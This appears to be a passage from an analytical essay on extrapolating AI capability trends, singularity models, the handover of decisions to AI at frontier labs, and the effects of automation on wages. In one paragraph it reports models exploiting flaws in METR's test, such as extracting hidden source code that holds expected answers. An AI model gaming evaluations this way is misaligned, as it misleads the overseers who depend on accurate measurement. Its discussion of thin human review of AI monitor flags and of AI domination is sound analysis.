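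METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to get round this by measuring every model in the same unit, human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR timed people with the right expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in software. It then ran each model on the same tasks, fitted a curve showing how the model's success rate fell as the tasks got longer, and read off the length at which the curve crossed 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in five minutes, because the hour is the time people take. When it announced the method, METR (2025) said it was unclear how the fast rise in horizons corresponded to real-world effects, since the models of the day could not reliably do even fairly low-skill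 computer work such as that of a remote assistant.

METR's first estimate was that horizons doubled every seven months. Later estimates are mostly faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's 2026 revision of the test, puts growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), up from about threefold a year before 2024. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. After METR published new measurements in November 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) put it at 3.6 months. Much of the spread comes from the choice of period, since a line fitted from 2019 includes the slower early years. The forum post also expected the pace to drop back in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly raising the share of compute they spent on reinforcement learning (training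 by trial and reward), and that share can't keep rising forever. If the November figure is right, the slowdown has not started.

Faisal, citing the news site The Information, also reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Call that 40 hours. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will manage a working year, about 2,000 hours, needs a factor of 50, which is 5.6 doublings:

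5.6 × 3.6 months ≈ 20 months, or mid-2028;

5.6 × 7 months ≈ 40 months, or early 2030.

Both calculations assume that the doubling time stays fixed. If instead the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, then infinitely many doublings fit into 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, and the horizon becomes infinite. Doublings could speed up like this because a system that can run a one-year project may already have the skills a ten-year project needs. Each doubling could also take longer than the last. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Kokotajlo, has a model in which one parameter controls whether doublings speed up or slow down. Changing that parameter alone can move the date at which AI takes over coding from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The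 METR note offers a model with 8 parameters instead of 33.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks that no such curve can settle the matter. One degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is as much progress as going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks. Lewis says the same of every measure of AI ability, so "exponential" growth may reflect the choice of scale as much as the ability being measured. His point is fair, but it weakens the claim that AI is speeding up more than it weakens a forecast of how long a task AI will be able to complete. An employer with a week-long task wants to know when AI can do it, whether or not each step along the way was an equal amount of progress.

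### When the test runs out

Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast using this kind of extrapolation in January 2026, when the longest horizon on record was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40. A few weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours. In Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called her forecast much too conservative. November's horizon of a working week is at the edge of her range with more than a month of the year left, though METR had changed the test by then.

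She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months a doubling. The test had too few long tasks, METR's staff had often guessed how long people would take on them instead of timing anyone, and the best models were solving nearly everything. Cheating also makes the measurements less reliable. METR's (2026) result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the evaluators counted the model's attempts to exploit flaws in the test, such as extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

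In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's fix to its test in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the team added more open-ended work and tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the old ones. The test can now measure somewhat more capable models, but it relies more on estimates of how long people would take. Results on the open-ended tasks differed from those in the main chart. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is harder to test and train for than programming, because a computer can't check the choice automatically the way it can check whether a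 program runs.

Scores on other tests also depend on the set-up. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with supporting software that OpenAI had built for it, but 62.7% with the neutral software that the test's organisers use to compare companies. The organisers said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. On GDPx, a newer test made of long tasks from 11 fields, the best model scored 12% and every model scored zero in law, according to the Turkish site Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). The tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and so have a reason to find things that models can't do. Safety filters lowered the scores of two of the top three models.

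### From test tasks to paid work

Forecasts about jobs need evidence of how well AI does real work rather than tasks designed as tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents succeed at tasks from the company's own researchers. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

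Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes figures like these as proof that the famous charts are misleading. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. He expected some gap, because METR had said that an expert in a field might do its tasks up to ten times as fast as its timings suggest. He also makes the stronger claim that the length of task AI can handle in practice is growing much more slowly than the charts predict.

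OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. Assuming the two groups of tasks take 3 and 6 hours, and fitting the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR uses, gives a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October, which is a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon hardly moves, from about 13 minutes in March to 17 in October. With only two points per curve this is crude, but it suggests that AI is getting better at long tasks much faster than it is getting reliable at short ones, and that Naam and the people he criticises are each right about one part of the same curve.

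Whether the 50% or the 80% figure matters depends on the job. Somebody who can check answers quickly, such as a programmer with good automatic tests, can use an agent that fails half the time by running it again. For somebody who can't, the relevant figure is the 80% one, or more likely a 99% one that nobody has charted. Displacement in medicine or law could therefore lag far behind the headline chart, while displacement in software keeps pace with it.

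Trends in actual use have also been hard to extrapolate, though the errors haven't always been in the same direction as Naam's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, reviewed a survey in which 421 people had forecast AI progress during 2025. Their median forecast for the hard mathematics test FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would keep growing two or three times a year, but it grew almost fivefold.

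### The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project uses these trends to forecast dates, and its method has changed a good deal in a year. It forecasts the arrival of the *automated coder*, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its model originally did this by estimating what time horizon such a system would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted "huge weaknesses" in this approach, above all that nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would.

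They now prefer to use *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. An AI that is no help has an uplift of 1, so they subtract 1 and extrapolate the rest. For example, using invented numbers, if uplift is 1.5 today and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, then uplift reaches 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after eighteen months. They extend the trend until uplift reaches the level they expect of an automated coder.

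A METR report overtook that update within three months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research from the inside. They found that scores on Anthropic's internal index of ability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. In informal polls, staff with access to Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as normal. If those estimates are even roughly right, most of the individual gain does not carry through to the company's overall progress.

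Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took the report to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Before the report, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

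They reached this by several routes:

| What they extrapolate | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per point on Epoch's index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
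| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on the same METR report or on what two or three companies have said about themselves. The model in the last row gave a probability of less than 4% to something that then happened, which may be due to unlucky parameters or a mistake in the model's design. Keeping only the runs that fit corrects for unlucky parameters but hides a design mistake. The team looked for such a mistake and could not reach a firm conclusion. They also said that they had published quickly and might have made errors, though they doubted that any would change the overall result.

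Outsiders can't check the main input either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. This could be consistent with METR's assessment, which ruled out only training compute as an explanation, but it would mean that AI accounts for less of the gain.

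The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complains that people are making revisions they should have made sooner. I think he is right, since all three of the group's updates in 2026 moved the dates earlier, and forecasters who can guess the direction of their next revision should already have made it. The forecast is also conditional on nobody slowing down, which is no longer a safe assumption. The Indian Express reports that Amodei has called for a voluntary slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI.

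### Problems that compute barely touches

For some problems, more compute adds very little ability, although the discussion so far has assumed that ability keeps growing with compute. Suppose a planner has to make *n* yes-or-no choices and can only find the best plan by checking every combination. There are 2^n combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work. A thousandfold increase in compute is about ten doublings, since 2^10 = 1,024, so a computer that could handle 50 choices can now handle 60. Another thousandfold increase takes it to 70.

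Early research on language models found something similar. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model's error in predicting the next piece of text fell as a power of the compute used in training, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplied the error by

10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89,

a cut of about 11%. To halve the error would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Later researchers got better returns by balancing the size of the model against the amount of text, so the exact figure is now history. Even at the time it was a poor guide to ability. Small cuts in error went along with models that could suddenly translate or write working programs, and nobody has a formula that turns one into the other.

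The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh uses computational complexity theory to argue against a technological singularity. The theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For many problems, the work required by every known method grows exponentially, so even exponentially faster computers make only steady progress on them. Walsh argues that an AI that redesigns itself is still a computer and faces the same limit however clever it is, so he sees no reason to expect runaway growth in its intelligence.

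The usual reply is that these results describe the worst cases, which people rarely need to solve. Finding the shortest route through a set of points, for example, is very hard in the worst case. Yet in 2006 a team of mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists, although the number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits. They ruled out huge groups of routes without checking each one. A route 1% longer is far easier to find and would have satisfied most businesses.

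The limits set by complexity theory apply to brains as much as to chips, so they give no reason for AI to stop at our level. Chess generalised to ever larger boards provably takes exponential work, yet computers still beat the best human players on the ordinary board. Displacement and domination only require AI to be better than people at the problems that come up.

It is also unclear which problems are hard. Much of today's encryption relies on problems that nobody has found a quick way to solve, but that nobody has proved to be difficult. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that in late 2026 the US National Security Agency and other American bodies issued a statement on recent cryptographic advances, and that large technology companies called for a rapid move to newer encryption. He had not yet worked out what had happened.

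Walsh's argument still works against the most extreme forecasts, in which intelligence grows without limit. It may also apply to how fast AI improves. If finding better AI designs is a search in which each improvement is much harder to find than the last, progress would slow no matter how many AI researchers joined in. We can't determine from complexity theory whether AI research is like that.

### Ability and authority

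If the AI Futures Project is right and a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, a company could use it to advise its scientists, which would be augmentation. The company could also dismiss the scientists and leave the board in charge, which would be displacement. Or it could let the system run the company, which would be domination if the practice spread and nobody could reverse it. All three outcomes are compatible with the same level of AI ability, because the outcome also depends on which decisions people hand over to the system.

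AI companies are the best place to watch people hand tasks over to AI, since they use the most able systems first. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety group Apollo Research, separates the handover of work, of review and of decisions. The handover of work has gone furthest. Claude now writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Review is following quickly. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Decisions have been handed over the least. People still set the overall direction of research and make the important go/no-go calls, such as whether to release a model.

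The report's summary is more alarming than this. It takes the fact that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research work to mean that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions such as safety assessments. But the body of the report says humans still make those decisions. An AI can lead a project by planning and running it while somebody else decides whether it goes ahead.

Pistillo and colleagues give a good reason to think that decisions might also pass to AI. As AI does more of the work, each human decision holds up the process more. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without that waiting, the same sessions could finish up to five times as fast, so a company that kept its people in charge would give up that speed while its rivals might not. But this pressure comes from competition, not from ability itself.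 A law requiring a named person to approve every release would limit the transfer of decisions to AI however able the systems became, and a careless company could hand over its decisions to a system that was not very good.

Forecasting who will hold authority would require counting decisions, such as the share of model releases that a person had enough time to consider and could have stopped. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report measures of this kind to the US government under a common standard. Companies now disclose such figures sporadically, each using its own measure, so there is no trend in authority to extrapolate.

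## Extrapolating the long-run growth of complexity

The trends in compute and time horizons cover a few years or decades, but an older argument extrapolates from billions of years of history. It puts life, culture and machines on one accelerating curve of complexity, or of information processing, that ends with people merging with machines or with machines succeeding them.

### One curve from cells to computers

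Kurzweil calls his version the *law of accelerating returns*. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that an evolutionary process keeps speeding up because it uses the methods from one stage to create the next. The first cells took billions of years, the major steps of the Cambrian explosion (a burst of new animal forms) took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Technology then began to evolve faster than DNA. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) divided all of history into six epochs, the fifth of which is the merger of human technology with human intelligence.

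*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical essay, quotes Ray Kurzweil's two best-known predictions, that by 2029 an AI will do everything any human can and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. A billion is about 2^30, so if the growth starts from human level in 2029, intelligence must double 30 times in 16 years, or about once every six months.

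Kurzweil expects humans to merge with AI, but this doesn't follow from the curve. In the 2001 essay he wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control", and that superhuman intelligences would look after unenhanced people using a trivial part of their power. People who declined enhancement would then be dominated by AI, even if it treated them kindly.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, extrapolated similar trends in computing power and expected machines to succeed humans. His 1988 book *Mind Children* describes intelligent robots as humanity's offspring, who inherit its culture and then outgrow it. He also thought people might copy their own minds into machines, so his forecast allows for some merger.

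The economist Robin Hanson replaced complexity with something easier to estimate, the size of the world economy. By his rough figures, it doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industry spread. The growth rate was roughly steady within each era, but rose about 280-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Another jump of that size would leave the economy doubling every three weeks to three months. The cause Hanson favours is cheap brain emulations that can do human work. He extrapolates from only two transitions, and the foraging figure depends on guesses about how many people lived tens of thousands of years ago.

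### Growth that reaches infinity

These forecasts draw on two kinds of growth that can look alike for a long time. If a quantity *N* grows in proportion to its size, then

dN/dt = aN, which gives N = N₀e^(at).

This is exponential growth. *N* doubles at fixed intervals and is finite on every date. Now suppose growth is proportional to *N* raised to a power *p* above one:

dN/dt = aN^p.

Dividing both sides by N^p and integrating gives

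1/N^(p−1) = 1/N₀^(p−1) − (p−1)at.

The right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at

t* = 1/[(p−1)aN₀^(p−1)].

At that moment *N* becomes infinite, which mathematicians call a *finite-time singularity*. When *p* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes ten years, infinitely many doublings happen within twenty years.

Kurzweil borrowed the word "singularity", but his growth rates always stay finite. He found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reports that Kurzweil preferred growth proportional to *N* log *N* (Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*), which gives a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. This equation does not single out any date. Kurzweil's date of 2045 is when the curve passes a level he chose, and if he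 had chosen a millionfold increase instead, the same pace would have given about 2040.

Critics sometimes confuse exponential growth with growth that becomes infinite by a finite date. The historian Michael Bess discusses Kurzweil's claim that the whole twentieth century amounted to twenty years of progress at the pace of 2000, and that the same amount of progress would next take fourteen years, then seven (Bess, in *Appendix L*). If the steps kept halving, progress would be infinite by 2028, which is absurd. But Kurzweil's actual law is that the pace doubles every decade, which gives steps of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These shrink more and more slowly and their total has no limit, so progress stays finite at any date. Bess's broader complaint, that nothing keeps growing exponentially in practice, is harder to answer.

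### The population forecast for November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a finite-time singularity to the world's population. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. The three argued that people can communicate and cooperate against nature, so a larger population might grow faster per head. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that the best fit was

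N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

This is almost exactly the case where *p* is 2. The fitted curve reaches an infinite population at 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026. The date had a margin of error of five and a half years, so naming the day was a joke, but the curve fitted well, with a typical error of about 7%. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

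For 2020, the formula gives

1.79 × 10^11 / 6.87^0.99 ≈ 26.6 billion people.

There were about 7.9 billion.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual, UN estimates (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

The forecast did well for decades. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and the mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994. But the yearly growth rate had peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, and under the formula it should have kept rising. By 1980 the real rate was below the formula's, so anyone tracking the rate could have seen the failure about twenty years before it showed in the population totals.

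The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the Doomsday model's error to its lack of a limit from finite resources, and its sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, gets a reasonable fit by adding one. But resource limits are probably not why population growth slowed, since people did not run out of food. Women had about five children each in the early 1960s and have fewer than two and a half now, as fewer children die, more girls go to school and more couples use contraception. For most of history, better farming led to more people, and more people led to more inventions. Since the 1960s, better technology has mostly made people richer instead.

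The formula could not have held until the singularity anyway, because women could not have had children fast enough. It predicts that the population will double in about half the time left before the singularity, so in 2020 the doubling time was three and a half years. Women of childbearing age are about a quarter of the population, so to double it, each would have needed to have four babies in that period, plus more to replace people who died.

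### Objections to the long curve

Von Foerster's formula could be clearly tested against population counts, and it failed. The law of accelerating returns is much harder to test because progress has no unit of measurement. In January 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the pace of progress was doubling every decade, so the world would see a century of progress, at the 2001 rate, in only 25 years. That period ended in January 2026, and nobody can say whether he was right.

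Complexity has no agreed measure. If it means the length of a genome, an onion is about five times as complex as a person. If it means the length of the shortest computer program that can reproduce something, random noise scores highest. Kurzweil uses "order", meaning how well information fits a purpose. In evolution that purpose is survival, and bacteria have survived for more than three billion years, so it isn't obvious that people have more order than bacteria.

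The choice of scale also matters, as Lewis argued about measures of AI ability. Ord's example is chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so the programs have improved exponentially on that measure. Taking a logarithm cannot remove a singularity, because if a quantity reaches infinity, so does its logarithm, but other changes of measure can. For example, an infinite METR time horizon would mean only that a model had stopped failing at the kinds of task in the test.

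Complexity has no standard unit, so Kurzweil and others plot milestones such as the first cells, language, writing and the computer. The forecaster Theodore Modis, who compiled one of the best-known lists, objects that people choose the milestones after the fact. A modern author may list the personal computer and the internet separately but give the whole Bronze Age a single entry. Modis fitted his own list with an S-curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off. Its midpoint fell in the late twentieth century, so he expected change to slow after that.

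The usual graph of milestones can make a bias towards recent events look like accelerating complexity. It plots how long ago each milestone happened against the gap to the next one, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fall close to a straight line towards shorter gaps. But the gap after an event can never be longer than the time since the event, so every point lies on or below a fixed diagonal, and a short list of events with very different ages will fall close to it. Somebody's life story would do the same if it included her birth forty years ago, her wedding ten years ago, a new job two years ago, a holiday last month and lunch yesterday, because she remembers recent events in more detail. To test for this bias, a forecaster could compare lists written in different centuries. If each list converged on the year it was written, the apparent acceleration would come from memory.

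Even a well-measured trend can mislead, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. The standard equation for one is

dN/dt = aN(1 − N/M),

where *M* is the ceiling. When *N* is 1% of the ceiling, it grows at 99% of the exponential rate, and at 10% of the ceiling it still grows at 90% of it. With errors as large as those in von Foerster's data, the ceiling would be almost invisible until growth had clearly slowed.

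Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that when one levels off, another takes over. Computing went from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and speed per dollar doubled every three years until 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. This is his best evidence because speed per dollar can be measured in a definite unit.

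Kurzweil also predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019 and that three-dimensional molecular computing would follow. AI companies still use silicon integrated circuits, and estimates for the graphics chips that train AI put the doubling time at two to three years, so growth has continued but stopped speeding up. In aviation, no faster technology took over. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, and Concorde retired in 2003 without a successor. Kurzweil's reply that a new technology takes over when the old one reaches its limits fairly describes a century of computing, but calling it a law would require explaining why the next technology always arrives in time.

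### When growth feeds itself

In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil wrote that acceleration would continue once technology "takes full control of its own progression". The population loop broke because people stopped having more children as they got richer, but a company that earns more money can run more copies of an AI researcher. Several papers from 2026 work out when such a loop would sustain itself.

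They start from a standard economic model of research. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms and *L* the number of researchers. Then

dA/dt is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β).

The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is above zero because ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*, and

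dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β).

This is the equation from earlier, with *p* equal to 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates by itself only if λ/β is above 1. Even full automation of AI research would therefore not produce this acceleration if ideas get harder to find too quickly.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for this ratio in three subfields of AI. They calculate that if the ratio stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The group, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, calls the estimates uncertain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that efficiency and research effort have both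 tripled each year, which makes the ratio exactly 1. The disagreement about what happens after full automation therefore depends partly on whether the ratio is 1.0 or 1.2, and the data are too noisy to settle it.

For today's partly automated research, Cunningham and colleagues multiply that ratio by two more numbers. One is how much research effort rises with each point on Epoch's index of AI ability. The other is how much the index rises as algorithms become more efficient, which they put at 6.5. The loop sustains itself if

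1 × (gain in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1,

so each point must raise research effort by about 15%. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Its models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped engineers up at all. This works out at

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09,

or 9% a point, well short of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, because staff probably overestimate the gain and research also needs compute. But they expect the figure to rise, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are approaching the threshold.

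When METR studied Anthropic this autumn, the company's staff estimated a twelvefold gain in productivity, which allows a rough update. Going from fourfold to twelvefold would take about seven more points at 15% a point. The index had been rising by roughly that much every six months, so the estimate is almost at the threshold. It is probably still too high, because people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

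Crossing the threshold would also not guarantee that progress kept accelerating. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of limited acceleration a "growth spurt". Chan and colleagues add that large training runs can take three months or more, however quickly AI researchers think.

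Ord argues that ordinary growth equations treat feedback as instant, when in fact each generation of AI takes time to build the next. If this *generation time* cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit before any date, so no singularity can happen, however large each improvement is. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers doubling the speed of chips in two years, then one year, then six months, so that the speed becomes infinite after four years. This requires the generation time to shrink to zero. Ord thinks it more plausible that progress speeds up, settles into fast exponential growth as the generation time reaches its minimum, and finally levels off. Such growth could still be dangerous, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

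He also warns that no measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion will continue, because its continuing depends on the whole curve. Von Foerster's formula, for example, fitted nearly two thousand years of data before it failed. A better sign that growth was feeding itself would be AI progress that sped up while staff, compute and data grew no faster than before. METR's study of Anthropic ruled out only training compute as the cause of the speed-up.

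Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research budgets that companies spend on running AI systems. They suggest a cheap survey that asks research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If more researchers alone would hardly help, more AI researchers probably wouldn't either. Ord wants companies to report their generation times as well. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) combines similar quantities in one model, which tracks how much AI ability raises research productivity, how fast improvements get harder, and how long each improvement takes to feed back into research.

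Even a strong feedback loop would leave open whether AI augments, merges with, displaces or dominates humans. According to the same paper, people could keep a substantial role in the loop if they evaluated and used AI's research contributions efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI is more likely to accelerate first in work that computers can check, such as software and mathematics, which would widen the gap in displacement between those fields and medicine or law.

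## Modelling whether AI assists or replaces workers

If AI learns to do half of an accountant's work, she might serve twice as many clients, or her firm might employ half as many accountants. Economists study such cases with *task models*, which represent a job as a bundle of tasks and assign each task to a person or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. Economists then calculate what the remaining human tasks are worth.

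### Pay when machines take some of the tasks

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model an economy in which AI keeps getting more capable. The economy needs many small tasks, and a surplus of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. Machines can do a share Φ of these tasks. The stock of machines, K, is spread over that share, and the workforce, L, is spread over the rest.

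The formula is simplest with one unit of labour and an *elasticity of substitution* (a measure of how easily one task can stand in for another) of 0.5. Then

output Y = 1 / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²]

wage = Y² × (1 − Φ)².

With ten units of machines, the model gives these results:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
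| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation raises pay by making the output of automated tasks cheap and plentiful, so that the tasks that still need people become the scarce part of production. It also lowers pay by crowding the whole workforce into fewer tasks. In this example, the second effect starts to outweigh the first when about 70% of tasks are automated. At 91%, human work is no longer scarce, and a worker earns only what a unit of machinery earns. When Korinek and Suh made tasks harder to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of 0.2, wages rose until machines could do more than 80% of tasks and then fell by about 85%.

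Investment delays the fall. With 100 units of machines instead of ten, workers stay scarce until machines can do 99% of tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the result of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. The race ends when machines can do everything. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) writes output at that point as

Y = A × F(K, L + M),

where A is the level of technology, K is ordinary capital and M is AI and robots. Machines now simply add to the number of workers, and companies can keep building more of them, so the value of each human worker falls.

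### Four paths to or away from full automation

Whether machines can eventually do every task depends on how hard the hardest tasks are. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the compute a machine needs to do them and simulate four scenarios. In "business as usual", some harder task always remains, and wages rise forever at roughly the pace of the past century. Two AGI scenarios assume a limit on task difficulty, because a human brain has finite computing power. Machines reach that limit after 20 years in one scenario and after five in the other, the two ends of a range Hinton gave in 2023. Output then grows about ten times as fast as under business as usual, while wages collapse. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a lot of work, perhaps most office work, but a long tail of hard tasks remains. Wages collapse, then recover once investment has made workers scarce again.

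Optimists often reply that technology creates new jobs, but Korinek and Suh answer that a new job usually recombines old tasks. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what output she wants, writes an instruction, reads the result and judges it, all of which people did before chatbots. On this view, a new job protects workers only if it includes something machines can't do. The argument is fair for very small tasks, but it doesn't show that machines will master all of them.

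Society could also reserve some jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible.

### Bottlenecks and comparative advantage

The table seems to support a common argument that people will stay valuable because they do the bottleneck tasks. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) argues that this will be true only for a while. He assumes that a finite amount of compute could do any kind of work, including physical and social work, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and gives energy production, logistics and science as possible examples. A growing economy needs ever more bottleneck work, and the number of people is limited,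 so compute eventually does all of it. People may keep some *supplementary* work, such as hospitality or crafts, which does not have to increase for the economy to grow. Restrepo discloses that he joined an advisory council at Anthropic in 2025.

Another common argument is comparative advantage, which Amodei expects to protect workers for some time. Suppose a person can review one contract or answer twelve customer calls an hour, while an AI system running on one chip can review ten contracts or answer twelve calls. The person is better at neither job, but an hour of answering calls takes the chip away from ten contracts and the person away from only one. The person should therefore answer the calls.

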